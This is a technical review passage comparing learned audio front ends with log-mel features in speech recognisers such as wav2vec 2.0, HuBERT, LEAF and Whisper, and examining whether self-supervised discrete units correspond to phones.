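Vieting and colleagues plotted this layer in 2023 and found band-pass kernels with wide bands and weak suppression outside them. The centre frequencies were spaced roughly linearly, and several kernels had more than one passband. About 14% of the kernels peaked at 0 Hz and another 10% at 8,000 Hz. At a resolution of 1,600 Hz, a kernel that peaks at 0 Hz is a low-pass filter that passes most of a voiced sound's energy.

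The plot looked almost the same for an encoder trained on untranscribed speech and for one trained only with transcripts. Vieting and colleagues read this as a sign that the two kinds of training lead to similar filters. Another possibility is that neither kind of training moved the kernels very far. Untrained kernels, once sorted, also lie close to a straight diagonal and cluster at its two ends, 0 and 8,000 Hz. A kernel's response at those frequencies is a real number rather than a complex one, so extreme values are more likely there. By a rough calculation, slightly more than a tenth of random ten-weight kernels peak at each end, which is close to the reported shares. A plot of the untrained layer would settle the question, but the paper does not include one.

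Kernel length probably explains most of the contrast with other recognisers. In the 2025 study by Vieting and colleagues, randomly initialised kernels of 256 samples came to resemble gammatone filters, while the wav2vec-style layer, trained on the same transcripts, looked much as it had in 2023. Their own network failed to train with kernels of 16 samples. Each of its later layers combines only three neighbouring channels at a time, whereas every later layer of wav2vec 2.0 combines all 512, which may be why wav2vec 2.0 can start with kernels of 10 samples.

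### Pure tones through the whole encoder

Researchers study the encoder's layers together by feeding in synthetic sounds and recording the output. Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, fed the pre-trained model one-second tones from 10 Hz to 8,000 Hz in steps of 10 Hz and averaged the output vectors over time. They then measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the vectors for neighbouring tones and added these distances up along the frequency axis. If the encoder represented low frequencies in finer detail, as the mel scale does, the running total would climb steeply at first and then flatten. It climbed almost evenly, and Choi and Yeo concluded that the encoder represents frequency linearly, unlike the mel and Bark scales.

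For a mel-like encoder, the bend should have been obvious. A step of 10 Hz is about 14 mel at 100 Hz but only about 1.5 mel at 7,000 Hz. Since cosine distance grows with the square of the angle for small angles, the early steps would contribute nearly a hundred times as much distance as the late ones.

However, the choice of tones weakens the result. The encoder moves forward 20 ms at a time, and in 20 ms a tone at any multiple of 50 Hz completes a whole number of cycles. Choi and Yeo had first checked that the output stays constant over time, using tones at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 Hz. For those tones every window contains the same samples, so the outputs had to match. The same arithmetic affects the frequency scale. A tone at 150 Hz contributes a single phase to its average, while its neighbours at 140 and 160 Hz each contribute five. If the encoder responds to phase, the multiples of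 50 Hz add extra distance at regular intervals along the axis, which would pull the curve towards a straight line. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

Vieting and colleagues repeated the exercise and got a less linear result. They also found that the encoder's outputs were much less sharply tuned than those of their own front end with 10 ms kernels. The encoder they tested lacked the seventh layer, so its window was shorter, at 15 ms. The two studies also measured different things. Vieting and colleagues plotted the tone that excites each output channel most, whereas Choi and Yeo measured how fast the whole output vector changes as the tone rises. That vector could change at a steady rate even if most channels were tuned to low frequencies. Vieting and colleagues judged the curve by eye, and neither study fitted it to the ERB scale. The evidence supports a spacing somewhere between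 linear and auditory, but it comes from single tones, which poorly predict the response to speech in a network with seven nonlinear layers.

Choi and Yeo also tested sounds slightly closer to speech, made by adding three tones together. One tone stood for voice pitch and the other two for the lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which largely determine which vowel a listener hears. On a two-dimensional map of the output vectors, the resonances formed an orderly grid. XLS-R, a multilingual version of the model, had a separate grid for each pitch, while in the large English model the pitches fell into a high and a low group. XLS-R also had vectors in the region of the rounded front vowel [œ], as in French "neuf", where the English model's map was nearly empty. Training data changed the encoders much more than model size did, as efficient coding would predict. However, the map preserves neighbourhoods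 but not distances, so its gaps are weak evidence about particular vowels.

They deny that the encoder is equivalent to a spectrogram. In a spectrogram with narrow bands, tones at 100 and 200 Hz fall in different bands, so they are as far apart as tones at 100 and 8,000 Hz. In the encoder's output, the first pair is much closer together than the second. That suits a model whose training objective compares vectors by the angle between them.

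### Correlation with mel features

The strongest support for the mel claim comes from correlations. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) used canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer of wav2vec 2.0 with 80 mel features on about 150,000 frames of audiobook speech, after averaging or downsampling to match the time spans. Given a layer's vector x and the mel vector y, the method finds the weights v and w that maximize the correlation between the sums vᵀx and wᵀy. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is an average of these correlations, with more weight on the directions that account for more of the input, and it cannot exceed 1.

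The score rose with depth over the first few layers. In the large models it stayed above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second Transformer layer. Vieting and colleagues summarise this plateau as layers 3 to 7 of the encoder. Pasad and colleagues inferred that the model learns to compute features much like mel filterbank features.

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, extended the comparison to eleven models, including HuBERT and WavLM. They computed the scores on held-out data, whereas the first study had used the same data to find the weights and compute the score. The pattern remained, and in every model the last convolutional layers or the first Transformer layers correlated highly with mel features. They also tested a network with random weights. Its convolutional layers showed a trend of their own, which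 Pasad and colleagues attributed to an architecture that already resembles the mel calculation, but its scores were only as high as the lowest ones in the trained models. Training therefore brings the encoder closer to mel features.

The method cannot detect how the frequency bands are spaced. It allows any weighted sum of channels on either side of the comparison, so mixing the mel bands with an invertible matrix would leave the score unchanged. Before the logarithm, mel band energies are weighted sums of the energies in a linear-scale Fourier spectrum, so a layer that computed that spectrum would match them perfectly. Taking the logarithm makes the match inexact, but the test still isn't much better at telling one scale from another. Neither study ran the same comparison with linear, Bark or ERB bands.

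The table of windows gives another reason for caution. The fourth layer covers 80 samples, so it can separate tones only if they are at least about 200 Hz apart, and averaging its outputs over 25 ms does little to improve that. Eight of the 80 mel bands are centred below 200 Hz, yet the layer still scores above 0.75, so the score must mostly reflect the broad shape of the spectrum. This is plausible because a few components capture most of the variation in speech band energies, as in the earlier analysis of Dutch vowels that Davis and Mermelstein cited. A high score also doesn't show what else the layer encodes, since 80 mel features can account for at most 80 directions in its 512-dimensional space.

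*Evaluating the Representation of Vowels in Wav2Vec Feature Extractor* (De Cristofaro, Vitale and Vietti, 2025) used a different measure and found almost the opposite trend. It estimated the mutual information between MFCCs and each feature encoder layer of a multilingual model fine-tuned to recognise phonemes. This was highest in the second layer (0.104) and fell to 0.008 in the sixth. But a classifier trained to tell front vowels from back ones in TIMIT improved from 68.0% accuracy on the first layer to 95.7% on the sixth, compared with 93.1% on MFCCs. Always answering "front" would have scored about 65%, so the first layer alone barely helps with this task.

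The two trends may be compatible. Mutual information of this kind usually relates one number at a time, while canonical correlation combines hundreds of channels, so information spread thinly over many channels would show up only in the canonical correlation. The vowel result is modest, since the gap between the sixth layer and MFCCs is 14 vowels if a fifth of the 2,682 vowels served as the test set.

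### Replacing the encoder

Yang, Beramendi Caballero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Universal Local Speech Feature Extractor Through Distillation*, trained a small network to reproduce the encoder outputs of HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, another self-supervised model of the same design. The network takes 400 raw samples and has two fully connected layers of 1,024 units. When it replaced the seven convolutional layers in these models, performance on a broad set of speech tasks was nearly unchanged, and it used 3% of the arithmetic. The network was not trained on wav2vec 2.0's encoder outputs, and when it replaced that encoder, performance was slightly lower after some further pre-training. The original encoders of HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec were similar but not identical.

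Each unit in the first of those two layers is a 25 ms filter, as long as a log-mel window and long enough to act as a mel band. So a single bank of long filters and one more layer can approximate what seven layers of very short kernels compute. Yang and colleagues do not report the frequency responses of these 1,024 filters. The filters' centre frequencies and bandwidths would be the most direct evidence yet of whether the encoder has anything like mel spacing.

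Mel features are a less complete substitute. In *On the (In)Efficiency of Acoustic Feature Extractors for Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, Parcollet, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 on plain mel features and got clearly more word errors than with the learned encoder. Adding two convolutional layers on top of the mel features closed nearly all of the gap, though part of that gain may come from timing, since the version with extra layers received mel features every 10 ms and the plain one every 20 ms. Yang and colleagues compared a HuBERT trained on mel input with one trained on the waveform. The two transcribed speech about equally well, but the mel version recognised only 88.1% of spoken keywords, against 95.4% for the waveform version.

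Through training, the encoder learns most of what log-mel features contain, in a form that a weighted sum can recover. That seems to be most of what the Transformer needs for transcription. But the output also carries information that mel features lack, and none of these studies shows that its frequency axis follows the mel scale in particular. The layers may also resemble the early stages of hearing. In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) found that HuBERT's early convolutional layers were better at predicting simulated responses of the auditory nerve, and its late convolutional layers were better at predicting those of the midbrain.

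## Accuracy comparisons and the front ends in use

If mel features discarded something that a recogniser needs, a network that reads the waveform should make fewer errors than the same network reading mel features. Comparing error rates tests this, but only in one direction. Log-mel features are a fixed function g of the waveform x, and no calculation can add information about the spoken words w, so

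I(w; g(x)) ≤ I(w; x)

where I(w; x) is the mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about the words that x removes. The best possible recogniser for waveforms is therefore at least as good as the best possible one for mel features. When a waveform system loses, its input still contains everything that the mel features do, so the cause must be the network or its training. When a waveform system wins, mel may have discarded something useful, but the learned front end may also just have more channels or suit the later layers better.

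Small gaps in accuracy between systems mean little. Many of the comparisons use LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks whose harder test set has about 52,000 words, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points there is about 160 words. Most studies also report only one result per system and don't show how much it varies between training runs.

### Speech recognition since 2015

Early waveform recognisers made more errors than mel-based ones, until Sainath and colleagues matched the accuracy of log-mel features in 2015 with a network trained on over 2,000 hours of speech. Of the layers after its filters, one made the network less sensitive to small shifts in time and another made it less sensitive to small shifts in frequency.

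Later results are mixed. Two recent studies extend the comparison beyond audiobooks and newspaper text. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Vieting, Kannen and colleagues, 2025) used telephone conversations, and *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (Loweimi, Yue and colleagues, 2026) counted wrong phones on TIMIT instead of wrong words. The table gives error rates in percent, which are comparable only within a row because the networks, the training and sometimes the unit of error differ between rows.

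| Study | Training speech | Log-mel | Learned front ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeghidour and colleagues, 2018, harder LibriSpeech test | 1,000 hours | 11.92 | 11.24 (40 filters), 10.47 (80 filters) |
| Vieting and colleagues, 2023, harder LibriSpeech test | 960 hours | 7.2 | 7.5 and 7.6 |
| Vieting and colleagues, 2025, harder LibriSpeech test | 960 hours | 5.6 | 5.9 to 6.3 |
| Vieting and colleagues, 2025, telephone speech, standard training | 311 hours | 11.5 | 12.4 |
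| The same, with stronger augmentation | 311 hours | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| Loweimi and colleagues, 2026, TIMIT phones | a few hours | 14.1 | 15.3 to 15.8 |
| The same, after training on newspaper text | 80 hours more | 13.1 | 12.3 to 12.6 |

The largest gain from learned filters, reported by Zeghidour and colleagues in 2018, is smaller than it looks. Their mel baseline had 40 bands. Using 40 learned filters instead lowered the error by 0.7 points, and doubling the number of filters lowered it by another 0.8, but they did not train a mel system with 80 bands. The gain was also mostly on difficult recordings. On the easier test set, the error was almost the same with mel (3.45%) and 40 learned filters (3.44%). Their front end passes on only smoothed energy, as a mel filterbank does, so the gain probably came from the number, positions and shapes of the filters and not from phase. By comparison, a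 better language model, the component that scores how plausible a sequence of words is, lowered the mel system's error by 2.6 points.

In 2023 Vieting and colleagues tested a Conformer, a Transformer with added convolutions, with two learned front ends. One was the wav2vec 2.0 encoder without its last layer, and the other was their own two-layer design. They judged both competitive with mel. The wav2vec 2.0 encoder was 0.1 points better than mel on the harder development set but 0.3 points worse on the harder test set. It has 4.1 million weights and their own design has 26,000, yet the two differed by only 0.1 points on the test set.

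They also loaded the encoder's weights from a wav2vec 2.0 model pre-trained on the same 960 hours without transcripts. The error stayed at 7.5% when they fine-tuned these weights and rose to 7.8% when they froze them. They suggest that pre-training mainly benefits the Transformer. If so, the low error rates of self-supervised models are not evidence that those models have found a better front end than mel.

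The group's later LibriSpeech study reports that learned front ends performed clearly worse than log-mel features. On the harder test set, though, the gap between log-mel features and the group's two-layer design was 0.4 points in both studies. Changes in training between the studies lowered the error rates of both front ends by 1.6 points.

In the later study, Vieting and colleagues gave the same generic network five different first layers: two Fourier transforms with a 25 ms window (one keeping only magnitudes, the other also keeping phase), a frozen gammatone filterbank, a trainable gammatone filterbank, and filters that started at random. The error rate was 5.9% or 6.0% for all five, against 5.6% for log-mel features with their usual layers. Mel energies are weighted sums of squared Fourier magnitudes, so the network with the magnitudes had at least as much information as the log-mel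 system and still did worse. Adding phase did not help. Vieting and colleagues suspect that the training explains the gap, because they varied the speed of the recordings only within narrow limits and had tuned the log-mel baseline more.

### Augmentation, data and the rest of the network

The telephone study directly tests the suspicion about training. With standard training, the learned front end overfitted, fitting the training speech closely but doing worse than log-mel on new speech. Recognisers usually limit overfitting with SpecAugment, which blanks out random blocks of time and frequency in the input features. Neighbouring log-mel channels cover neighbouring frequencies, so a block removes a whole region of the spectrum. A learned front end's channels are in arbitrary order, so the same block removes unrelated slices. The network can also spread information across channels before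 the blanking and recover it afterwards, and the filters behind the blanked channels receive no training signal.

Vieting and colleagues blanked out blocks in a Fourier transform of the recording, converted the result back to a waveform and fed that to the network. On their development set, this lowered the learned system's error from 13.2% to 12.8%, and longer blanks in time brought it to 12.6%. Sorting the learned channels by frequency before blanking them did not help, perhaps because some filters have several passbands. The team also sped up or slowed down each recording by up to 30% without changing its pitch. Together, the two methods cut the learned system's test error by 1.1 points and the log-mel system's by only 0.2 to 0.3, which closed nearly all of the gap between them.

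Few of the extra weights are in the filters. The front end has about 21,000 weights, but it outputs 750 numbers per time step, compared with 80 for log-mel, which enlarges one later layer from 1.3 million weights to 12.3 million. Some of the overfitting may therefore come from the larger output rather than from learning filters.

Loweimi and colleagues show the effect of data most directly. They trained their systems on TIMIT alone, and again after pretraining on newspaper text read aloud. The extra speech cut the phone error of the waveform network with free kernels from 15.8% to 12.3%, but cut the filterbank system's only from 14.1% to 13.1%. The filterbank system also received three pitch-related features besides its 80 mel bands, so the comparison slightly favours it. Without pretraining, the waveform networks with parametric filters did better than the one with free kernels; with it,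 they did slightly worse. This would be expected if a fixed filter shape makes up for a shortage of data, though the differences are at most half a point.

The mistakes hardly depended on the front end. Both kinds of system mainly confused vowels with diphthongs and semi-vowels (sounds such as [w] and [l]), and stops with fricatives such as [s]. After the extra training, the waveform network improved most on nasals, fricatives and semi-vowels. Loweimi and colleagues conclude that the common confusions reflect how similar the sounds are.

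The amount of data cannot explain the whole pattern. Zeghidour and colleagues also beat mel on the 80-hour newspaper corpus (3.7% against 4.1% with 40 learned filters), while the recent LibriSpeech systems lost with twelve times as much speech. A likely explanation, though no study has tested it as a whole, is that the baseline changed. The 2018 systems predate SpecAugment and the Conformer. Researchers have since refined both mostly with log-mel input, so a learned front end inherits settings chosen for log-mel. A stronger network can also compensate for imperfect filters, which leaves less room for learned filters to improve accuracy. The telephone study supports the augmentation part of this explanation. Testing the rest would require training the same pair of front ends with weak and strong networks and several amounts of data.

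### Other tasks

Transcription may depend least on the front end, because it ignores the speaker's identity, mood and surroundings. *EfficientLEAF* (Schlüter and Gutenbrunner, 2022) compared LEAF with fixed mel filters on six classification tasks. It also introduced a faster version of LEAF, which uses short kernels for wide bands and, in place of LEAF's normalisation, takes a learned logarithm and subtracts each channel's median. The fixed mel system used the same kind of normalisation as the faster version, but with frozen settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over three training runs.

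| Task | LEAF | Faster version | Fixed mel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Language spoken | 91.5 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| Emotion in the voice | 50.2 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Musical instrument | 69.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Pitch of a note | 92.2 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Bird species | 42.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

The faster version and fixed mel, which differ mainly in whether the filters are learned, are within 1.5 points of each other on every task except birds, where the gap is 3 points and the mel score varied by about 2 points between runs. LEAF does noticeably better on language and worse on emotion, and both differences appeared when Schlüter and Gutenbrunner swapped the normalisation. The language advantage did not hold on the validation recordings, where fixed mel beat LEAF by 79.8% to 74.2%. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner conclude that neither learnable front end consistently beats mel.

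This contradicts the original LEAF study, in which LEAF led log-mel by three points on average. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner lowered the learning rate during training instead of keeping it constant, which improved every front end and narrowed LEAF's lead. They also found that the learned centre frequencies and bandwidths stayed close to their starting values. In this experiment, raising the front end's learning rate made some of them move further, but accuracy fell. Excerpt length mattered more than any of these choices. Training and testing on 8-second excerpts instead of 1-second ones raised accuracy on birds from about 42% to about 72%.

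Self-supervised models also have mixed results. The mel-input HuBERT that Yang and colleagues tested was worse than the waveform version at recognising keywords, finding a spoken query in recordings and recognising what a speaker wanted. But it was slightly better at identifying speakers (75.1% against 73.1%) and at separating overlapping voices, where one would expect phase to help most. The waveform version's advantage therefore does not clearly depend on whether a task needs phase.

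### Keeping mel spacing and changing the rest

Some of the gains over log-mel come from systems that keep mel spacing. In *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend*, Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026) adapted a small version of Whisper to conversations between children and a tutoring program. With log-mel input, the model's word error rate was 13.16%. They replaced the Fourier transform with 80 fixed band-pass filters, still spaced by the mel formula, and tracked the strength of each band over time, smoothing out changes faster than about 25 Hz. This lowered the error rate to 11.99%. Normalising the mean and variance of each channel lowered it to 11.47%, and using a learned PCEN instead, the normalisation that LEAF uses, lowered it to 11.08%.

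The new front end beat log-mel even though OpenAI had trained the model on log-mel features. Its 2.1-point gain is larger than any in the LibriSpeech comparisons, but its centre frequencies did not change, so a front end that beats log-mel has not necessarily improved on the mel scale. In the keyword-spotting experiments of *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting* (2026), filters with learned frequencies did worse than frozen mel-spaced filters of the same kind.

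The triangles matter little too, at least to a large recogniser. Camargo (2026), in *MelT*, dropped them and measured the energy of each stretch of sound only at the 80 or so frequencies where they would have been centred. With a standard 25 ms window, each measurement mostly captures sound within about 80 Hz of its frequency. Near 7,000 Hz the centres of 80 mel bands are about 240 Hz apart, so roughly a third of the spectrum there barely registers. Without retraining, Whisper models of medium size and above still had word error rates statistically equivalent to those with their normal input. Recognisers evidently tolerate losing a good deal of detail at high frequencies, which may be why the exact widths of learned filters affect accuracy so little.

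### Tonal languages

The strongest recent claim against mel concerns tonal languages. In the April 2026 study by Chauhan and Pundhir, ERB-spaced filters did better than mel on five tonal languages, but LEAF had the lowest error rate of all (25.8%). LEAF lowered the error rate from 35.2% to 26.9% on Vietnamese and from 28.4% to 22.8% on Mandarin, but only from 15.2% to 14.5% on English.

Their main result is a gap of 12.5 points in error rate between tonal and non-tonal languages with mel features (31.2% against 18.7%), which they attribute to the mel scale. They scored tonal languages by character and non-tonal ones by word, although the abstract calls both word error rates. Getting one letter wrong in a four-letter Vietnamese word is a 25% character error but a 100% word error. The two averages are therefore on different scales and the gap between them has no clear meaning. Scoring Vietnamese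 by word would probably make it look even worse. They also tested every language on 2,000 recordings but do not report how much training speech each had, which varies greatly between languages in Common Voice, the volunteer-recorded collection they used.

Comparisons within one language avoid both problems and show a large improvement, but it is less clear that learning caused it. LEAF had 64 filters, while the mel front end had 40. LEAF also includes PCEN, and adding PCEN to the mel front end lowered the tonal error to 28.9%, nearly half of LEAF's total gain. The fixed ERB bank, with only 32 filters, was within 0.6 points of LEAF, less than the reported uncertainty of about 1 point on each. SincNet, whose 64 filters were also learned, had an error of 30.8%, about the same as mel.

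Pitch does seem to be involved. In one test, Chauhan and Pundhir checked whether a recording was closer to another with the same tone than to one with a different tone. It was in 71.2% of cases with mel features, 82.4% with ERB and 83.7% with LEAF, whereas for vowels the three were within 2 points of each other. They explain the difference by saying that mel bands are too coarse to follow pitch, and estimate that telling tones apart requires a resolution of 3 to 5 Hz. But they do not discuss the fact that a 25 ms window cannot separate frequencies less than about 40 Hz apart, whatever the spacing of the bands. The ERB bank therefore could not have met that requirement either.

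The study also reports that, for tonal languages, LEAF ended up with 42% of its filters between 80 and 500 Hz, compared with 23% for mel. For LEAF, 42% would be 27 of the 64 filters, while the mel formula puts about 11 of 64 in that range. If the filters started at their mel positions and kept their order, the 27th would have had to move from about 1,300 Hz to below 500 Hz.

In the other studies of LEAF, filters trained on speech tasks barely moved. A higher learning rate does not obviously explain the difference, because Schlüter and Gutenbrunner started from the same rate as Chauhan and Pundhir, 0.001, and saw little movement. Recognising tones may pull filters towards low frequencies more strongly than spotting keywords or detecting speech does. But Chauhan and Pundhir do not report where the filters began, so the final positions do not show how far they moved.

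### What current models take as input

Most speech models with published descriptions still start from log-mel features. Whisper uses 80 mel bands. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model from Alibaba, uses 128. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts 16 kHz audio into 128 mel bands, with the standard 25 ms window and 10 ms step. The team trained the model's audio encoder from scratch on 40 million hours of speech.

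That is about 20,000 times as much speech as Sainath's group had in 2015. If a shortage of data were the only obstacle to learned front ends, this team could have used one. The report does not explain why the team chose mel features, but they have practical advantages. They take far less computation, and in Schlüter and Gutenbrunner's tests a fixed mel front end processed about 340 times as many examples per second as LEAF. Mel features also work with existing augmentation methods and encoders.

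With 128 bands, the exact scale also matters less. Between 0 and 8,000 Hz, 128 mel bands are about 22 mel apart, which is 14 Hz at the bottom of the range and 33 Hz at 1,000 Hz. The 25 ms window cannot resolve differences that small, so switching to Bark or ERB would add little detail below 1,000 Hz, where the scales differ most. The features are also not much more compact than the waveform, with 12,800 numbers per second compared with 16,000 audio samples.

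Many recent models also use a learned codec, a network that compresses sound into discrete labels and can turn them back into sound. Qwen3.5-Omni takes in speech as mel features and uses codec labels for the speech it produces. Some codecs also take mel features as input. *EntangleCodec* (2026) describes one whose input is a 128-band log-mel spectrogram with a 43 ms window, so a language model that uses this codec's labels still depends on an engineered filterbank.

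Google's Gemma 4 family uses both approaches. One of its speech encoders takes log-mel features (*How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, 2026). The 12-billion-parameter model, which Google announced in June 2026, has no audio encoder. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes some Gemma models as feeding the raw waveform directly into the language model, and the 12-billion-parameter model is probably one of them.

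*LLM can Read Spectrogram* (Fan, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports that a language model had a word error rate of 3.8% on easy audiobook recordings, against 2.0% for the large version of Whisper, and 7.7% on parliamentary speeches, against 9.5% for Whisper. On recordings of meetings, the language model often refused to transcribe or replied that it detected no speech, which pushed its error rate above 100%. These results suggest that a language model can learn to recognise speech without an engineered filterbank, though not yet reliably. The comparison with Whisper is weak evidence about the front end itself, because the two models differ in almost everything else.

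Fan and colleagues removed the large encoder that normally processes mel features and fed 80-band log-mel features to the language model through a few small convolutional layers. On Microsoft's internal tests, this model's error rate was 11.3% higher, in relative terms, than that of a system with a pre-trained encoder. Training on about ten times as much speech reduced the difference to 3.8%. The language model can therefore learn much of what an encoder contributes.

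*Audio-Native Speech Recognition* reports a failed attempt to do without both the encoder and the mel features. The language model stayed frozen, and training changed only a small set of added weights and a shallow layer that converted short frames of sound into the model's input. The word error rate stalled near 94%, and the system wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording. The working version used a frozen Whisper encoder, which takes log-mel input.

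## Clustering: do discrete units correspond to phones?

Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT assign labels, or discrete units, to short slices of speech. Researchers have compared these units with transcriptions that mark when each phone occurs. The units carry a great deal of information about phones, but each phone usually corresponds to several units, and some of the models' design choices make the units more likely to match phones.

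### Where the units come from

In wav2vec 2.0 the units are pairs of entries from the learned codebook. A linear layer gives each of the 640 entries a score, and the model picks one from each of the codebook's two lists. A hard choice like this is a problem for gradient descent, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same and gives no direction for improvement. Baevski and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise nᵥ to each score lᵥ and computes

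pᵥ = exp((lᵥ + nᵥ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((lₖ + nₖ)/τ)

The model uses only the entry with the highest p, but training adjusts the weights as if it had used a mixture of all the entries in proportion to p. The temperature τ starts at 2, which spreads the probability over many entries so most of them receive some training. It then falls gradually to 0.5 in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger one.

Two design decisions favour phone-like units. First, the 100 wrong answers at each hidden position come from the same recording as the right one, so a code that described only the speaker's voice or the room would be the same for all 101 candidates and could not identify the right one. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) describes this need to encode different information at different moments as a built-in bias towards phonetic units. Second, Baevski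 and colleagues chose discrete targets over continuous ones. With the encoder's original vectors as targets, the model identified the right one more often during training (78% of the time instead of 62%), but the word error rate after fine-tuning rose from 8.0% to 8.6%. They suggest that continuous vectors keep details of the speaker and background, which make the training task easier without helping recognition.

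*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) gets its units in a separate step, using k-means clustering. K-means starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. In HuBERT's first round of training, the vectors are MFCCs, each with 39 numbers made up of 13 coefficients, their rates of change, and the rates of change of those. The clustering sorts them into 100 groups, and the group numbers become the training labels. HuBERT then receives the waveform with spans of about 200 ms hidden and learns to predict the labels of the hidden parts.

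For the second round, Hsu and colleagues ran k-means again, this time with 500 clusters on the output of the first model's sixth Transformer layer, and trained a new model from scratch on the new labels. Their larger models went through a third round, with labels from the second model's ninth layer.

MFCCs are computed from a mel filterbank, so HuBERT's initial training targets already contain mel information. The correlation that Pasad and colleagues found between HuBERT's early layers and mel features is therefore weaker evidence of what the model learns by itself. wav2vec 2.0 is the better test because it showed the same correlation without MFCC-based targets.

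### Measuring the match

To compare units with phones, researchers give every time step two labels, a phone y from a transcription and a unit z from the model. The simplest score is phone purity:

purity = Σⱼ p(j) · maxᵢ p(i | j)

Here p(j) is the share of time steps with unit j, and p(i | j) is the share of those steps that belong to phone i. Purity is the accuracy of translating each unit into its most frequent phone. Cluster purity is the average share of a phone's time steps that fall in its most common unit.

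Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) uses the whole distribution:

PNMI = I(y; z)/H(y) = 1 − H(y | z)/H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the phone before one knows the unit, and H(y | z) is what remains afterwards. A PNMI of 0.7 means that the unit removes 70% of the uncertainty. The V-measure, another common score, also takes into account how many units there are:

V = 2 · I(y; z)/(H(y) + H(z))

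Purity and PNMI can both rise simply because there are more clusters. Suppose an invented recording has 16 time steps, eight of [s] and eight of [f], and a useless clustering puts four steps of each sound in each of two units. Splitting each unit in two at random raises both scores if each half happens to contain three steps of one sound and one of the other. Giving every time step its own unit raises both scores to their maximum.

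| Units | Steps of [s] and [f] in each unit | Phone purity | Cluster purity | PNMI | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 and 1, or 1 and 3 | 75% | 37.5% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 100% | 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Phone purity doubled even though the clustering learned nothing about the sounds. Randomly splitting one of the original units into equal halves leaves its purity unchanged about half the time and raises it otherwise. Chance matters less when every unit has thousands of steps, but extra clusters still raise phone purity by dividing the sounds more finely. When Hsu and colleagues increased the number of MFCC clusters from 100 to 500, phone purity rose from 0.335 to 0.356 and PNMI from 0.255 to 0.287, while cluster purity fell from 0.099 to 0.031. Purity scores are therefore comparable only between sets with the same number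 of units.

ABX discrimination compares three snippets of speech instead of counting units. A and X contain the same sound, B contains a different one, and the test checks whether X is closer to A than to B. The score is the percentage of wrong answers, so guessing gives 50%. In the within-speaker version all three snippets come from one person, and in the across-speaker version X comes from someone else. Adding clusters does not automatically lower the ABX error and can raise it, because two examples of the same phone may then receive different units.

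### How well the units predict phones

Baevski and colleagues compared the codebook with phones in an appendix to the wav2vec 2.0 paper. They ran the large model, before fine-tuning, on the TIMIT training set and counted how often each codebook combination coincided with each of 39 phone classes. They then plotted the probability of each phone given the code, which shows that many codes specialise in particular sounds. Silence has many codes, as expected given that it makes up 22% of the labelled data.

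They do not give a purity or PNMI score, and the plot probably makes the match look better than it is. The training set yields about 563,000 codes, counting repeats. *Wav2vec-C* (2021) describes a wav2vec 2.0 training run that used 15% of the 102,400 possible combinations, or about 15,000. If the large model used a similar number, each code would occur fewer than 40 times on average, often at neighbouring steps of the same phone. Many codes would then look specialised partly by chance, as in the invented table. An earlier model, *vq-wav2vec* (2019), used 23,000 different codes on 960 hours of audiobooks, so having far more codes than phones is normal for this family.

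The evidence for HuBERT is stronger because Hsu and colleagues used few units and scored them. The table lists the PNMI of several sets of training labels. The last column gives the word error rate on the harder LibriSpeech development set after pre-training on those labels and fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech.

| Source of the labels | Units | PNMI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
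| MFCCs | 100 | 0.243 | 17.9% |
| MFCCs | 500 | 0.276 | 18.4% |
| First HuBERT model, layer 6 | 500 | 0.637 | 11.9% |
| Second HuBERT model, layer 9 | 500 | 0.704 | 10.8% |
| Recogniser trained on transcripts | 8,976 | 0.809 | 10.4% |

Most of the phone information did not come from the MFCC seed. In a separate test with 100 clusters each, MFCCs scored 0.253 and the first model's sixth layer scored 0.575, so the model's clusters contained more than twice as much phone information as the labels it had learned from. These scores varied little between repeated runs of k-means.

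The gain depends on hiding part of the input. With MFCC labels and 100 clusters, the word error rate was 17.9% when HuBERT predicted only the hidden steps, 29.6% when it predicted all steps, and 96.4% when it predicted only the visible ones. A model can label visible steps just by imitating the clustering, but to label hidden ones it has to learn which sounds tend to occur near each other, and phones describe those patterns well.

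These experiments still cannot show how much the mel scale contributed, because every set of labels that Hsu and colleagues produced without transcripts derives from MFCCs. Training a new first model on clusters of a linear-frequency spectrum would test this. Transcripts may also have had a small influence. The sixth layer of the first model was about the best at matching phones, which can be measured only with labelled speech, and Hsu and colleagues do not say whether they chose that layer for this reason.

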